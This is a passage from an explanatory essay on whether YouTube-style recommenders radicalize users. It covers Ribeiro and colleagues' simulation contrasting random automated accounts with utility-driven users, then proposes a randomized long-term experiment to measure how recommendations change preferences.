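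The recommender finds the ten users whose histories most resemble the current user's. It scores each item by the share of those users who consumed it, giving more weight to the most similar ones, and offers 20 items the current user hasn't consumed. To build up these histories, users first interact with the system about 60 times each on average, picking items with probability proportional to utility. The researchers then erase one user's history, replace it with a single item, and follow that user for 20 steps.

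In one simulation, the user picks recommendations at random, like an automated account. In the other, the user starts with an item from their favourite topic and then chooses by utility. The difference between the two rules is very large for most users. The table applies the published parameters to a list of three far-left, four left, six centre, four right and three far-right items.

| User | Chance of picking a far-right item from the list | Far-right share if choosing from the whole catalogue |
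|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 15% | 12.5% |
| Number 300 of 600, a centrist | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| Number 540 | 30% | 25% |
| Number 588 | 56% | 50% |

When users picked at random, recommendations shifted towards the far left and far right, whatever item the users started with. For those who started with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17%. When users chose by utility, centrists rarely received or chose extreme items. Users with far-right tastes received hardly more far-right content than in the random simulation, so they consumed less of it than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue, an effect Ribeiro and colleagues call deamplification.

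The model can therefore reproduce both sets of findings with the same recommender. An automated account that accepts every recommendation drifts towards niche content, while most people shown the same content ignore it. Politics matters here only through the size of the audience, so the same could happen with other niche subjects, such as Japanese carpentry.

The two simulations also use different standards. The random one tests whether extreme recommendations increase, while the other compares consumption with what users would choose from the whole catalogue. A far-right share of 17% is an increase by the first standard and a shortfall by the second. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that people with unmet demand turn to subscriptions and other websites, but the model includes neither. They tested one set of parameters and describe the result as similar to an existence proof, meaning that it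 shows a possible explanation but not that the explanation is correct. YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommender could also explain some of the disagreement between studies from different years.

A later experiment partly tests the idea by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Ribeiro, a co-author, as saying that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably consume less radical content than they typically do. The 2023 model predicts the same for users with far-right tastes, who would choose such content about half the time and receive it about 17% of the time, but it predicts the opposite for centrists.

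Preferences in the model are fixed, so it can't show whether repeated exposure would give a centrist a taste for extreme videos. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest extending the model to let preferences change. Studies of browsing records can't answer the question either, because someone who subscribes to an extreme channel today may have discovered it through a recommendation years ago.

### Data that could reveal preference dynamics

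To estimate how recommendations change preferences, researchers would need to vary exposure at random for months and repeatedly ask the same people what they like. Let p be a person's liking for a topic, with 0 meaning indifference, and e the number of extra showings they receive by chance. A simple model of the change in liking is

change = (b₀ + b₁p)e + d(p̄ − p)

where p̄ is the person's usual level. Under mere exposure to appealing items, b₀ is positive and b₁ is negative, so everyone moves towards the topic but those who already like it move less. Under self-reinforcement, b₀ is near zero and b₁ is positive, so likes and dislikes both grow. A simple form of boredom makes b₁ negative with b₀ near zero. Under hedonic adaptation alone, b₀ and b₁ are both zero and only d matters.

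The groups need to include people who dislike the topic, because their responses best distinguish mere exposure from self-reinforcement. Someone who gives an unusually low rating in one survey will tend to give a higher one, closer to their usual level, in the next, with or without recommendations. Random assignment keeps this common source of error from biasing the comparison, because it affects both groups equally.

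The surveys should not display predicted ratings, because seeing them influences people's answers. After the experiment, everyone should receive the same feed for a while so that researchers can see whether any difference lasts. Researchers would also have to keep surveying people who leave the platform, or the remaining sample would overrepresent those who enjoyed the extra content.

Small effects require large samples. If individual changes on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting an average difference of 0.1 between two groups takes about 3,500 people in each. Short tests can also miss much of an effect, as experiments on behaviour show. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry experiments, cites a YouTube test of more varied recommendations in which the effect on daily viewing grew over more than four months. At the music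 service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year.

Recent studies have carried out parts of this design. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment at Netflix that randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million, showed each group more of one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, for five weeks, and measured the effect on what people chose.

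Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, measured preferences directly by asking 160 people to rate 52 everyday preferences, from food to attitudes toward risk, in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants also named a new experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the planned experiences that took place, between two and five of those six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be inconsistency in how people answer, but it suggests that a study of recommenders would have to separate small effects from large changes in preferences due to other things in people's lives.

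| Study | Random change in exposure | Length | Stated preferences or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube experiments | Yes | 23 minutes on average | Before and after |
| Luo and colleagues, bedtime videos | Yes | One week, then eight weeks of tracking | No |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Yes | Five weeks | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | 13 weeks | Seven surveys |

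The Facebook field experiment on borderline videos also varied exposure without measuring preferences. Liu and colleagues review a longer study of opinion that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. The study led them to consume more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

Outside researchers may soon be able to combine these elements. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a news platform that lets researchers test recommenders on continuing users and survey them before, during and after a study. Its developers found little or no published research on how people's experience of a recommender changes over time, or on how long an intervention takes to have an effect. A large platform could add the missing measurements by surveying a small share of its users. Surveying 3,500 people in each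 Netflix group would have involved less than half a percent of its users.
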